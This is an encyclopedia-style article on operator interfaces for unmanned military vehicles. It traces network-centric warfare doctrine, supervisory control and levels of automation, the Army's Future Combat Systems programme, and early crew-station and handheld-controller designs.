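# Operator interfaces for unmanned military systems under network-centric doctrine

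## Network-centric warfare and the supervision of machines

Operator interfaces for unmanned military systems are the screens, controllers and software through which people direct vehicles with nobody on board, such as drones, ground robots and robot boats. In the United States, planners of the early 2000s wanted many of these vehicles to fit the doctrine of network-centric warfare, the idea that forces linked by data networks fight better than the same forces acting separately. The doctrine mostly concerns information and command, and includes little about steering robots, but it requires large numbers of sensors and weapons spread across the battlefield, and somebody has to direct them. Engineers and psychologists had studied that kind of work since the 1960s under the name of supervisory control, in which a person intermittently instructs and monitors a computer that itself runs the vehicle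 or process.

### What the doctrine claimed

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka introduced the idea to a wide military readership in a January 1998 article in *Proceedings*, the journal of the US Naval Institute. They argued that attention should move from the platform (the single ship, tank or aircraft) to the network, that planners should treat each actor as part of an adapting ecosystem, and that organisations in such an ecosystem must make strategic choices to adapt or even survive. Cebrowski later ran the Office of Force Transformation, a Pentagon office for military reform, whose 2005 booklet *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* repeats these three themes. The themes came from American business, and Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marine Corps objected early on, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*, published in the same journal, that Cebrowski and Garstka had relied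 on studies of companies to support a claim about war.

Alberts, Garstka and Stein gave the full statement of the concept in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999). They defined it as a way of generating combat power by networking "sensors, decision makers, and shooters", but wrote that it was still "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality".

Cebrowski's office set out the claim as a chain of four tenets, which AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, traces to a 2001 Defense Department report to Congress. A robust network improves information sharing. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone a common awareness of the situation. Common awareness lets units collaborate and synchronise themselves, and speeds up command. Together these effects "dramatically increase mission effectiveness". The office called the tenets a working hypothesis.

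For the first link Alberts and colleagues offered some arithmetic. Suppose each organisation on a network has a 5 percent chance of holding a fact that a planner needs. With *n* organisations connected, the chance that at least one of them holds it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which comes to about 23 percent for five organisations, 40 percent for ten and 72 percent for twenty-five. They admitted to oversimplifying. The formula treats the sources as independent, and it counts the fact as found once it sits anywhere on the network, although a person still has to pick it out from everything else that twenty-five organisations send.

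Self-synchronisation means that units coordinate directly with one another, without waiting for orders to pass through a hierarchy. It needs at least two networked units, a shared picture of the situation and agreed rules for responding when that picture changes. Supply is the easiest case. Tanks automatically report their fuel and ammunition levels, and a supply unit, following the agreed rule, sends trucks before anyone asks.

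Speed of command is the time it takes to recognise a situation, weigh the options, choose one and turn it into orders. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of the mid-1990s, Vice Admiral Clemins and his subordinates used e-mail, graphics and video conferences to cut their planning time from days to hours as two carrier groups moved in. In theory, enough speed would leave an enemy with no workable options. The 1999 book calls this "lockout" and acknowledges that it was unproven.

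The most direct figure for combat power comes from an Air Force comparison of F-15C fighters with and without data links. The links let pilots see where friendly and hostile aircraft were and who was engaging whom, and pilots who had them more than doubled their kill ratio. But each pilot flew only one aircraft, so the result may not hold for an operator who must run half a dozen vehicles. Alberts and colleagues also warned that networking a force without changing its organisation and training could make it perform worse.

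### Taking sensors and weapons off the platform

To hit a target, somebody has to detect it, identify it, decide to engage it, pass the decision to a weapon, and aim and fire, all within the time available. On a traditional platform, one crew does most of this with its own equipment. A fighter can therefore use its missiles only against targets that are both within missile range and within the area where its own sensors can tell friend from foe. That area is often smaller than the area the missiles can reach, so the fighter often cannot use their full range.

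A network lets one unit fire on what another unit sees. Alberts and colleagues used the example of a Hawk air-defence battery, whose commander had dedicated sensors and sole control over the missiles. In a networked force, a regional air-defence commander could borrow the battery's radar or assign its missiles. They also proposed moving sensors and weapons off large platforms altogether. The network would hold most of the intelligence, and a cheap weapon would need only to reach a given point at a given time. Many cheap, dispersed sensors with no crew aboard are close to being a fleet of small unmanned vehicles. The Predator drone over Kosovo in 1999 already worked somewhat in this way. Its operators sat in one place and its analysts in several others, while command posts elsewhere passed the targets to strike aircraft.

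Someone then has to manage all these separate pieces. The traditional solution is to add layers of command so that nobody has too many subordinates, but the 1999 book rejects this because layers slow information down. It offers self-synchronisation as one alternative and "battlespace agents" as another. These agents are software that would task sensors, alert commanders and turn a commander's intent into detailed instructions. The book predicts a heated debate over how many decisions to delegate, but also that complexity and tempo will force some delegation anyway. One of its main examples, the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability for air defence, already had a mode that matched weapons to incoming targets automatically, because there were too many decisions for people to make in the time available.

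Britain adopted a variant called network-enabled capability, whose slogan was the right information at the right place and time, "and not too much". In the United States, the successor to network-centric warfare is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The Pentagon later added "Combined" to the front of the name (CJADC2) to include allies. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that a first, minimal version was ready for use. Each service had been building its own part, the Army through Project Convergence, the Navy through Project Overmatch, and the Air Force through its Advanced Battle Management System.

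### Driving a robot and supervising one

Teleoperation is continuous manual driving or flying from a distance. A soldier who teleoperates a tracked robot to check a kilometre of perimeter fence at night has to watch the robot's video and steer it the whole way. The robot has to stop if the soldier looks up, or it may run into a ditch, and the soldier has to slow down if the radio link lags.

Under supervisory control, the soldier draws a route on a map, sets a speed, and instructs the robot to halt and send a picture if its thermal camera detects anything warm. The robot's computer then steers by repeatedly measuring the robot's position, comparing it with the route, and correcting its course. Engineers call this closing a control loop, and it is central to the strict definition of supervisory control in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984),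 written after a workshop of specialists. Under that definition, a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments, and receives information from a computer that closes the loop through its own sensors and motors.

Their account breaks the supervisor's work into five steps, which fit the fence patrol well enough. The soldier plans the route, instructs the computer, and monitors progress, making small adjustments. When the robot meets a fallen tree, the soldier intervenes, perhaps by driving it around the tree by hand. Afterwards, the soldier learns from the problem and plans a different route for the next night. Monitoring and adjusting repeat in a short cycle, while learning feeds back into planning only over a long one. Teleoperation remains part of the fourth step, as a fallback.

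The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with a manager and staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Similarly, one person with a suitable computer can in principle direct many lower-level controllers. Sheridan and Hennessy thought this ability especially important, and it also makes supervisory control attractive to an army short of soldiers. However, the supervisor cannot know everything that is happening and has to judge how far to trust the reports. An operator who trusts the automation too little spends extra time checking it, even if it works perfectly.

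Sheridan and Hennessy also remarked that the mere availability of computers seemed to be pushing government and industry into supervisory control, whether or not anyone knew how to design for it. They wrote this fourteen years before Cebrowski and Garstka's article, so network-centric doctrine can hardly have started the trend.

### Levels and stages of automation

An operator and a robot can share the work in many ways between the extremes of the operator driving the robot and ignoring it. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank arranged these on a scale of ten levels of automation, from the person deciding everything to the machine deciding everything. The table paraphrases the version of the scale that later writers usually reproduce, using the fallen tree as the example problem.

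| Level | What the computer does | The patrol robot at the fallen tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator finds a way round unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The map shows every passable detour |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The map shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The map highlights one detour |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The robot moves once the operator accepts |
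| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot moves in 20 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot takes the detour and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The detour appears only if the operator queries the log |
| 9 | Acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person | The robot reports only detours that its software rates as important |
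| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The operator has no part in it |

The scale is useful but a little odd, because levels 2 to 6 concern who chooses, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. A single number also describes one decision better than a whole vehicle, which may do some jobs alone and have little autonomy in others.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed that last problem in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The patrol robot might gather thermal images on its own, mark warm shapes for the operator, leave the response entirely to the operator, and then drive itself wherever the operator sends it. Calling the robot "autonomous" or "remote-controlled" would leave out these important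 differences between stages.

A difference of even one level of automation can matter to the operator. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter from the mid-2000s, describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. The level 2 display showed detailed tables with light filtering, while the level 3 display was graphical and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. In preliminary trials, military users generally found that the tables made too much work and that the graphical display left out detail they needed to understand the problem.

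### Consent, exception and the loop

At level 5, called management by consent, the machine acts only after the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes within a set time. If a distracted operator fails to respond, the machine therefore does not act under consent but proceeds under exception. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile has both modes, and its crews usually left it in management by exception, including in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

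Public debate more often uses the phrases "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. A person in the loop has to approve each action, which is management by consent. A person on the loop watches and can stop the machine, which includes management by exception. When the person is out of the loop, the machine selects and acts and no one can intervene, which is roughly the top of the ten-level scale. The phrases match the scale only loosely, since "on the loop" can also describe an operator who can halt an action already under way, a power that the ten levels do not mention.

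The word "loop" can also cause confusion because it has more than one meaning. In the military phrases, it refers to a loop of decisions, usually about using force. In the engineer's sense, the soldier supervising the fence patrol left the steering loop when the robot began to drive itself. Psychologists describe operators as out of the loop when they have lost track of what the automation is doing. A person whose approval is required can therefore count officially as in the loop while having very little idea what they are about to approve.

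### Where the two meet

Cummings and colleagues connected the two bodies of ideas by arguing that, for the operator, network-centric operations are a problem of human supervisory control. In their account, the doctrine depends on automation to move and sort information and to run dispersed systems. As automation spreads, people do less manual control and more planning and deciding. The network also increases the number of sources, the volume of information, the tempo and the uncertainty that these decision-makers must handle.

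In the 1999 book's formula, every added source improves the odds. Cummings and colleagues start instead from the Yerkes-Dodson law, an old finding in psychology, which they apply to workload: performance rises with load up to a moderate level and then falls. Added sources therefore stop helping the operator at some point, which is hard to predict because it shifts with the task, the tempo, the training and the level of automation. Alberts and colleagues acknowledged the danger of overload, but expected education, better tools and a clearer idea of what each user needs to solve the problem. These are more or less the subjects that Cummings and colleagues thought nobody had yet researched.

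Their list of what could go wrong has ten entries:

1. Information overload: more arrives than the operator can process. In one experiment with simulated Tomahawk missiles, performance dropped when operators had 16 to control.
2. Appropriate levels of automation: what to hand over, and how far.
3. Adaptive automation, which takes over or returns tasks as the operator's load changes: when it should switch, and whether the person or the computer makes the switch.
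4. Distributed decision-making and team coordination: people in different places have to share a picture and act on it together.
5. Complexity: a display meant to simplify a situation can give the operator more to work out.
6. Decision biases: mental shortcuts that mislead, among them automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking.
7. Attention allocation: how to divide attention among competing tasks and vehicles.
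8. Supervisory monitoring of operators: how a commander oversees people who are themselves overseeing machines.
9. Trust and reliability: relying on a system as much as it deserves, and no more.
10. Accountability: who answers for a decision that a computer made or shaped.

The entries overlap, and Cummings and colleagues did not rank them. The fourth addresses the doctrine most deeply. They cite research on teams suggesting that small, independent groups cope best with uncertainty. Because war is uncertain, network-centric forces would seem to need such groups, but these forces rely on sharing information, which makes groups dependent on one another. Alberts and Richard Hayes had proposed "edge organisations" in 2003, built on wide sharing of information and relations between equals, but Cummings and colleagues found very little in the proposal about how to set one up.

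## How Future Combat Systems turned doctrine into demands on operators

Future Combat Systems (FCS), which ran from 2003 to 2009, was the US Army's programme to build brigades of networked manned and unmanned vehicles. FCS had more requirements, and more complicated ones, than any earlier Army programme. Those that demanded the most of operators arose indirectly from the Army's wish for brigades light enough to transport by air. Light vehicles cannot carry much armour, so their crews would have to survive by knowing where the enemy was. Unmanned vehicles would collect much of that information, and soldiers in the same brigade would have to operate them.

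### Trading armour for information

General Eric Shinseki became the Army's chief of staff in June 1999, less than two weeks after the end of the Kosovo war, a 78-day air campaign in which the Army sent no unit into combat. That October he announced that the Army would develop the ability to deploy a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, a division within 120 hours and five divisions within 30 days. Several former officials later recalled that nobody had checked whether the 96-hour goal was possible.

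The Army's main tank, the Abrams, was too heavy at more than 60 tons. In January 2000 the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asked industry for ideas for a replacement. They left most things open but insisted that each vehicle weigh less than 20 tons ready to fight and fit in a C-130, a transport plane that can land on rough, unpaved airstrips.

The Army expected the shared awareness promised by network-centric doctrine to make up for lighter armour. In its wargames of the late 1990s, set in about 2015 to 2025, planners assumed that sensors and computers would lift most of the fog of war, even for companies and platoons. American units would find the enemy first and strike from a distance, so they would have less need of the heavy armour that had traditionally protected them in an ambush. The Army's slogan was "see first, understand first, act first, and finish decisively".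 The wargames could not show that this would work, because the players had assumed the awareness at the start. Planners at this stage were also mostly interested in the vehicles and put little effort into designing the network.

The Army wanted vehicles light enough for a C-130, which at first stood in for a large vertical-lift aircraft that it hoped to have one day. In 2002 the Army dropped that aircraft from its long-term budget but kept the weight limit, because too much of the operating plan depended on it. Yet a 20-ton load badly shortens a C-130's range, and when the Army compared routes from Washington state to Afghanistan, it found that vehicles of this size would arrive significantly faster by sea. Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, who managed the programme from 2001 to 2003, said in 2009 that the vehicle was never meant to fly in a C-130 in one piece and that the limit was there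 to keep the weight down. Other officers insisted for years that they did need C-130 transport. By 2005 the Army was aiming for 24 tons, but the early limit had already roughly determined how little armour the crews would have, and so how much they would have to rely on their sensors.

### Robots as the brigade's eyes

In 2001 the Army asked its Science Board, a body of independent advisers, how soldiers would work with these machines. Kenneth Oscar, the acting assistant secretary for acquisition, wrote the terms of reference, which *Ad Hoc Study on Human Robot Interface Issues* (Mulgaonkar, Dobbs and colleagues, 2002) reprinted with the answer. Oscar reasoned that forces that deploy quickly need light vehicles, which must survive "by means other than heavy armor", and that a networked team of manned and unmanned platforms could provide those means. He suggested that the unmanned platforms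 could serve as expendable sensors, supply carriers, radio relays and armed "wingmen".

Oscar did not expect completely autonomous robots until about 2020. Until then, soldiers would either teleoperate the vehicles or supervise them, letting the robots handle the routine parts of a mission and taking over the driving in the critical parts. Operators would therefore have the most difficult work when they also had the most other things to attend to.

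The Science Board had drawn up the basic concept in 1999 and called it an "ensemble". It would split the functions of a heavy tank among components of less than 20 tons each, much as a naval battle group splits its work between a carrier and its escorts. Most of the components would be unmanned, and the crew in charge of an ensemble would be smaller than the crews of existing vehicles. Mulgaonkar and colleagues concluded that the components would therefore have to be essentially autonomous. The concept was older than network-centric warfare. At the start of the 1980s, James Albus, a government robotics researcher, had proposed a manned vehicle surrounded by a protective swarm of unmanned ones.

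By 2002 the Army and its contractors had several concepts for FCS. In most of them, robot scouts of about five tons, robotic mules and aircraft of various sizes formed a screen around the manned vehicles. Some robots carried weapons, and units as low as the squad owned and controlled them. The concepts differed mainly in how capable their designers expected the robots to be. In a more modest Army project, a person drove the lead vehicle and robots followed. For the period after 2020, the panel imagined robots that took the initiative as members of a team, including a "RoboMule" that would talk with its soldiers and ask permission before leaving to refuel, though it admitted that such teams had been pictured only in science fiction.

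The plan eventually settled on eighteen systems, the network and the soldier, which the Army called "18+1+1". The Army described the programme as one of the most complex weapon acquisitions ever attempted, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), one of the yearly reviews by the office that audits programmes for Congress. Eight of the eighteen systems were manned vehicles, among them a tank, a troop carrier and a command vehicle. Three were devices that soldiers would leave in place: ground sensors, a missile launcher and a networked munition. The other seven were unmanned vehicles, and the Army repeatedly changed its plans for them. The table divides the Armed Robotic Vehicle into two rows because its versions had different outcomes.

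| Unmanned vehicle | Owner or job | Plan of 2003 | Plan of 2005 | Plan of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class I drone | Platoon | In | In | In, fewer |
| Class II drone | Company | Deferred | In | Out |
| Class III drone | Battalion | Deferred | In | Out |
| Class IV drone | Brigade | In | In | In, more |
| Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle | Soldiers on foot | In | In | In |
| MULE, a robotic carrier | Transport and mine clearing | In | In | In, fewer |
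| Armed Robotic Vehicle, assault and reconnaissance versions | Attack and scouting | Deferred | In | Out |
| Armed Robotic Vehicle, light version | Attack | In | In | In, more |

Giving each level of command its own drone fits the doctrine well, because a platoon can then look at the next hill without going through a higher headquarters. But someone in the platoon has to fly the drone. A Predator mission at the time took 24 people, according to Mulgaonkar and colleagues, and the hope was that one soldier would eventually control perhaps four robots. That would cut the number of people per vehicle nearly a hundredfold, although the 24 covered every part of a mission and not just the flying. The panel also left open whether a robot would need one operator to drive it and another to work its sensors or weapons, which matters a great deal for crew size.

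### What the Science Board found

Between August 2001 and March 2002, panel members visited Army bases and robotics laboratories, including two NASA centres. Mulgaonkar and colleagues found no programme that dealt systematically with how people and complex unmanned systems interact. They found that each project had made up its own interface, and summed up the results as "ad-hoc interfaces, built by engineers, for engineers".

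The robot that impressed them most was the Experimental Unmanned Vehicle, or XUV, from an Army Research Laboratory project called Demo III. Its operator pointed and clicked to give it waypoints and simple rules, such as keeping close to the tree line, and it could go out, gather information and return on its own. If it failed three times to work out a path, it handed the driving back to a person. But its interface had no effective teleoperation mode, so someone had to follow in a chase vehicle and steer the robot by direct sight. In combat, that would expose a soldier to the danger the robot was supposed to remove.

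Nobody had measured how well the XUV's interface worked either. A newer Army project was building a crew station to direct follower robots. Some of the contractors' work on the two projects overlapped, but the new project had a different interface, and its developers could learn nothing from the XUV's because no one had run the experiments. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had three interfaces for three robots and no measurements to compare them.

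The panel thought engineers were designing screens too early. They first needed to work out what information a person and a robot had to exchange, which depends on the mission, the terrain and the robot's abilities. Office computers had become easy to use once designers adopted the desktop metaphor, which matched how people already thought about files and folders. The panel asked what the equivalent would be for robots, but had no answer.

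Mulgaonkar and colleagues also warned that more autonomy does not necessarily mean less work. They rated robots on their own scale from 0, for remote control, to 10, for groups of machines acting by themselves, and put the XUV at 3 or 4. At the bottom of the scale, one operator drives one robot and always knows what it is doing. Near the top, the robot reports back much as a human subordinate would. Robots in between usually cope, but they fail often enough that someone has to be ready to take over. The operator then has to work out where the robot is, what has gone wrong and what might fix it before touching the controls. The panel drew a curve of workload against autonomy and noted that its exact shape was unknown. FCS planned to field its first robots somewhere in the middle of that curve.

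The Army's goals for its follower robots give an idea of the load. Engineers started from a robot that needed six operator interventions per kilometre and wanted to get down to one. They also wanted to raise its speed across country from 15 to 40 kilometres per hour. Suppose that a robot met both goals and drove steadily. The interventions per hour would go

from 6 × 15 = 90 to 1 × 40 = 40

so a sixfold improvement per kilometre shrinks to a little over twofold per hour, because the faster robot reaches its next problem sooner. The operator would still have to step in every minute and a half. With four such robots there would be 160 interventions an hour, or one about every 22 seconds. The engineers did not do this sum, and a robot on an easy road would need less help, but it shows how far even the targets were from one soldier comfortably running four vehicles.

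The panel had to draw on other fields for evidence that poor interfaces do harm. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators believed from an indicator light that a relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the valve was still open. The case is closely parallel to operating a distant robot, since a screen can easily show that an order to halt was sent without showing that the robot has halted. The panel's financial examples are less persuasive. Human engineering on a reconnaissance helicopter cost $74.9 million and saved an estimated $3.29 billion over twenty years, but a helicopter has its pilot on board, so the savings may not carry over to robots.

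Despite their findings, Mulgaonkar and colleagues urged the Army to include robots in the first version of FCS. At a minimum, they wanted followers with "a significant level of autonomy" and surveillance robots for limited environments. They argued that no one would discover what operators needed until soldiers had robots to use, and they proposed giving troops XUVs, with few changes, for testing and training. This argument is sound as long as engineers learn what operators need before they finalize the design.

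The panel may also have been too hopeful about the robots. It estimated that FCS needed robotic vehicles that could cross country at 40 miles per hour by day and 25 by night, and that existing ones managed 10 and 5. It praised remarkable progress in autonomous driving, but also wrote that no programme had a high confidence of achieving it. Herbert Dobbs, the co-chair, had been arguing in print for robotic fighting vehicles since 1993.

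### Eight months to act on the advice

The panel wanted the Army to settle how people and robots would interact in FCS before Milestone B, the formal decision to start full development. The Army originally planned to make that decision in 2006. On 5 September 2001, five days after the panel first met, Army leaders heard a proposal to move it three years earlier, and they soon accepted. Shinseki wanted the first unit in service by the end of the decade. The panel published its report in September 2002 and FCS passed Milestone B on 17 May 2003, so the Army had about eight months to act on the advice.

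Congress's auditors at GAO had already objected in 2002 that the Army was trying to develop many systems and a network in less time than the Pentagon normally needed for one advanced system. They suggested dividing the programme into smaller pieces, taking longer or demonstrating more of the technology first. The Army kept to its date. GAO later reported that Army leaders had started early partly to change the Army's culture, and that they considered the risks manageable.

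The rushed schedule damaged the program through its requirements. Many of the technologies were so immature that the officers writing the first requirements document could not tell what performance to ask for, and they left out minimum values. Engineers then began designing against requirements that were still changing in major ways more than two years after Milestone B. The top-level requirements, by contrast, were too rigid. Hardly anyone could change the C-130 limit, even after engineers had concluded that it was impractical, because Shinseki had put his authority behind it and other parts of the plan relied on it.

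Industry largely managed the design. In March 2002 the Army and DARPA chose Boeing, teamed with the engineering company SAIC, as lead systems integrator, the contractor that fits the whole system together and hires other companies to build the parts. The Army did this because it had too few engineers of its own for a job of this size. The arrangement was attractive for operator interfaces because one integrator, working with the Army, could insist on common parts and software across the vehicles, whereas the Science Board had found every project building its own. How far a common controller is possible also depends on technical standards. However, the Science Board panel feared that ground robots would "get lost in the shuffle" of such a large programme, since they had no sponsor within the Army comparable to those for tanks, aircraft and trucks.

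Boeing also had no control over the radios. FCS depended on the Joint Tactical Radio System, a family of radios that run largely on software, and on another Army programme for the wider battlefield network. Both had their own managers, who worried that news of their technical problems would get out. For several years they restricted their engineers from talking to their counterparts on FCS. At times FCS relied on more than a hundred outside projects, and by 2009 its staff had explored fewer than half of the technical connections they needed with them.

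The effect of the unfinished radios on the operator's screen has to be inferred. Teleoperation usually needs a high-bandwidth link because the driver steers by video, while a supervised robot can get by with much less data. Designers who do not know how much data the radios will carry cannot tell how often an operator will be able to take over and drive when a robot gets stuck. The safest guess is then to build more autonomy into the robot so that it needs less from the network, and the Science Board panel gave this saving in data as a reason for autonomy. The radio troubles left display designers without one of the basic numbers they needed, although this does not show that the troubles spoiled any particular display.

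### Two restructurings and the end

General Peter Schoomaker, Shinseki's successor, had units fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and wanted equipment for them sooner. In July 2004 the Army restored the vehicles it had put off the year before and added "spin-outs", in which existing brigades received equipment as soon as it was ready. Unmanned vehicles were its fourth priority, after the network, unattended munitions and sensors. The estimated cost of equipping 15 brigades rose from $77.8 billion to $120.2 billion in 2003 dollars, and the date for the first operational unit moved from 2010 to 2014. According to the programme office, the Army's own changes accounted for at least nine-tenths of the increase. The spin-outs also diverted people from work on the long-term requirements.

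In January 2007 the Army cut the programme again, after Congress had reduced its funding for several years. It dropped the Class II and Class III drones and the two larger armed robots, and moved the networked munition out of the main programme. All of these were unmanned systems, and they had also been the first cut in 2003, along with a recovery vehicle. The 2007 cuts look only partly like what the Science Board panel had feared, because the Army also ordered more of the Class IV drones and the light armed robots. The programme's estimated cost fell only slightly, to $113.2 billion, and the last brigade would not get its equipment until about 2028.

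In June 2008, the Army also shifted the planned first spin-outs from heavy brigades, whose soldiers ride in tanks and armoured carriers, to infantry brigades, where the need in Iraq and Afghanistan was greater. This changed the interface requirements, because a soldier in an armoured carrier can sit at a crew station with large displays and vehicle power, but a soldier on foot needs a controller and batteries light enough to carry.

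By then the wars had undermined FCS's original plan to rely on information in place of heavy armour. Insurgents hid roadside bombs among civilians, and the Army could not get tactical intelligence good enough to replace physical protection. The Pentagon spent $25 billion on heavily armoured, mine-resistant trucks while the FCS engineers were still trying to save weight. The Army had assumed that a force built for high-intensity war between states would also dominate smaller conflicts, and it was slow to revise the operating concept when this proved wrong.

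Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, announced on 6 April 2009 that he would cancel the FCS manned vehicles and restructure the rest of the program. He objected that the vehicles' design, which relied on "greater informational awareness" to compensate for thinner armour, did not reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also disliked the contract's fees, saw unanswered questions about the vehicles' design, and saw no role in the plan for the new mine-resistant trucks. Because he objected to the manned vehicles and how the Army was buying them, the cancellation is poor evidence about whether soldiers could have operated the robots. The Pentagon's acquisition chief formally ended FCS on 23 June, after the Army had spent about $14 billion.

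All eight manned vehicles were cancelled. Their thin armour had been the main reason for giving brigades so many robots, which were supposed to protect them. The Army kept the smallest robots, the Class I drone and the Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle, in a first package for its infantry brigades. The package also contained two kinds of ground sensor, the missile launcher, a vehicle radio and a kit for connecting them to the network. Within about three years, only a few items in the package were still in development.

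## The crew stations and handheld controllers

When the Army began designing crew stations and handheld controllers for FCS, it could build on nearly twenty years of work on vehicle displays. It had much less experience designing for soldiers on foot, who turned out to be harder to equip.

### From tank maps to the Warfighter-Machine Interface

*Soldier-Machine Interface for the Army Future Combat System* (Morrison, Konya and colleagues, 2003) reviewed ten digital interfaces that FCS designers might learn from. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the Pentagon, published it in April 2003, a month before FCS entered full development. The oldest interface in the review was the InterVehicular Information System (IVIS), a small single-colour display for the commander of an M1A2 tank. Engineers started work on IVIS in the mid-1980s, and the first tanks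 to carry it appeared in 1992. It showed the commander's own position and those of other tanks in the unit, and could display five overlays of information such as obstacles and enemy positions. It could also exchange 22 kinds of ready-made report by radio, including requests for artillery fire. The commander worked it with push buttons.

The successor to IVIS was Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below, or FBCB2. It consisted of a screen, a processor and a keyboard that the Army could add to almost any vehicle, connected by a radio network modelled on the internet. Planners expected a typical brigade to have more than a thousand FBCB2 units. Both systems showed soldiers where everyone was and let them send messages, but neither could control robots.

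The Warfighter-Machine Interface, which Boeing and SAIC were developing for FCS, was supposed to do both jobs with the same software across the brigade's vehicles. Operators would use it for tasks such as viewing a route, entering a new waypoint, watching sensor video and consenting to fire. The first version spread these tasks over several displays, and the second put them on one display, with menus and panels around a large map. The engineers divided the software into four layers. One handled the displays and controls, and another gave every screen the same look. A third let programmers plug in applications for particular roles, and the last kept the display software separate from the military applications. In principle, the engineers could then change what a robot operator's software did without redesigning the screen.

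The engineers could not list in advance everything operators would need, because no army had ever fought with such a brigade. They planned to build the interface first and confirm the requirements as it matured. Six years later, *Soldier Machine Interface for Vehicle Formations* (Cosenzo, Capstick and colleagues, 2009) reported that some parts of the interface were only partially defined and that FCS had not yet addressed how an operator would manage vehicles moving in formation.

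Morrison and colleagues found that all ten interfaces were built around a map or some other picture of the terrain, and nearly all used video screens. The screens had improved a great deal since IVIS, but the controls had changed more slowly, from push buttons to the keyboards, mice and touch screens of office computers. None of the ten used the advanced controllers of the video game industry, although Morrison and colleagues noted that consumers had already tested those by buying them.

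The most enthusiastic reports concerned SC4, a command system that the Army used only in simulations. It reportedly cut the time needed to plan and prepare an operation to about two hours, and commanders stopped holding meetings to issue orders. But the simulator had no mud or vibration, and all SC4 computers could share data with one another, which the Army's real command systems had trouble doing. These trials therefore suggest what good map displays could achieve once command systems can share data reliably.

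### What suits a soldier on foot

Morrison and colleagues thought that screens suited headquarters staff much better than soldiers on foot. Their argument starts from working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Vision carries the most information of any sense, but takes the most time and attention to process. Touch and smell carry far less, but people react to them quickly. A brigade commander faces a more complicated situation than a rifleman, but usually has longer to think about it and is somewhere fairly sheltered. The rifleman is already busy watching and listening, and a screen distracts from the surroundings.

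They used this to derive a design model that matches the senses to the level of command and the phase of battle. The table lists their recommendations, with the preferred sense first.

| Level | While planning | While fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade | Sight, hearing | Sight, hearing |
| Battalion | Sight, hearing | Sight, hearing |
| Company | Sight, hearing | Hearing, sight |
| Platoon | Hearing, sight | Hearing, touch, sight |
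| Individual soldier | Hearing, sight | Touch, smell, hearing |

If the model is right, information has to change form as it moves through the brigade. A threat shown as a symbol on the commander's map might reach a soldier as a tone or a vibration, and headquarters would have to turn the soldier's spoken report back into a symbol. Sound would be the common link because people at every level can use it. Morrison and colleagues also qualified a tenet of network-centric warfare. They wrote that giving everyone the same picture does not necessarily give them the same understanding, since a company commander and a rifleman need different things from it.

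The model was speculative, and the paper presented its curve relating command level to the senses as notional, without testing it. The paper ranked the senses partly by how early each had evolved, which is a loose guide to what a soldier can use under fire, and recommended smell without describing any device that could send a message that way. The model also mostly concerns information that somebody sends to a soldier. A soldier who teleoperates a robot has to see through its camera, and vibration cannot replace the video. At most, touch might tell the soldier that the robot has stopped or that someone is approaching from behind.

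Of the ten interfaces, the Integrated Mounted Warrior came closest to a solution for people outside a vehicle. It was a helmet display with voice control that added about six pounds to what the wearer carried. Its designers meant it for tank crews who had left their tank but still wanted access to FBCB2. Morrison and colleagues thought its voice control could also help infantry.

### Inside the crew station

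TARDEC, the Army's vehicle research centre in Michigan, began work around 2000 on experimental crew stations from which two soldiers could run their own vehicle along with unmanned ground vehicles and drones. The test vehicle had to fit in a C-130. A safety driver sat in front, with the two crew stations behind. Each station had three screens and a pair of control handles, and TARDEC planned to try touch screens, speech recognition, directional sound and indirect vision, in which the crew sees outside through cameras.

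The screens showed different information depending on the soldier's job. A commander saw the broad tactical picture, and a deputy commander had the controls for individual robots. Together, the displays covered driving, reports, maps, sensor images and the condition of each unmanned vehicle. With only two people to do all this, a soldier might have to switch between jobs on the same screens.

TARDEC later installed crew stations and self-driving equipment on a modified Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured carrier. A status bar for each vehicle showed in text how far it was from the formation's leader, and a map showed the vehicles as moving icons. In field trials in 2006, the map lost too much detail when operators zoomed out far enough to see the whole mission, and they could not make sense of the status bar while their own vehicle was moving. In later evaluations, users asked for one screen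 for controlling every vehicle in a convoy. They also wanted the map to follow the formation automatically and the software to highlight any vehicle in trouble.

Cosenzo and colleagues, working at TARDEC, the Army Research Laboratory and a contractor, used these complaints to design a new interface. They followed the FCS screen rules wherever they could. These rules divided the display into fixed zones, with a large panel for the main task, small panels for supporting information, tabs for moving between tasks, and a toolbar. The interface was designed for the platoon leader and a "robotics technician" responsible for the unmanned vehicles.

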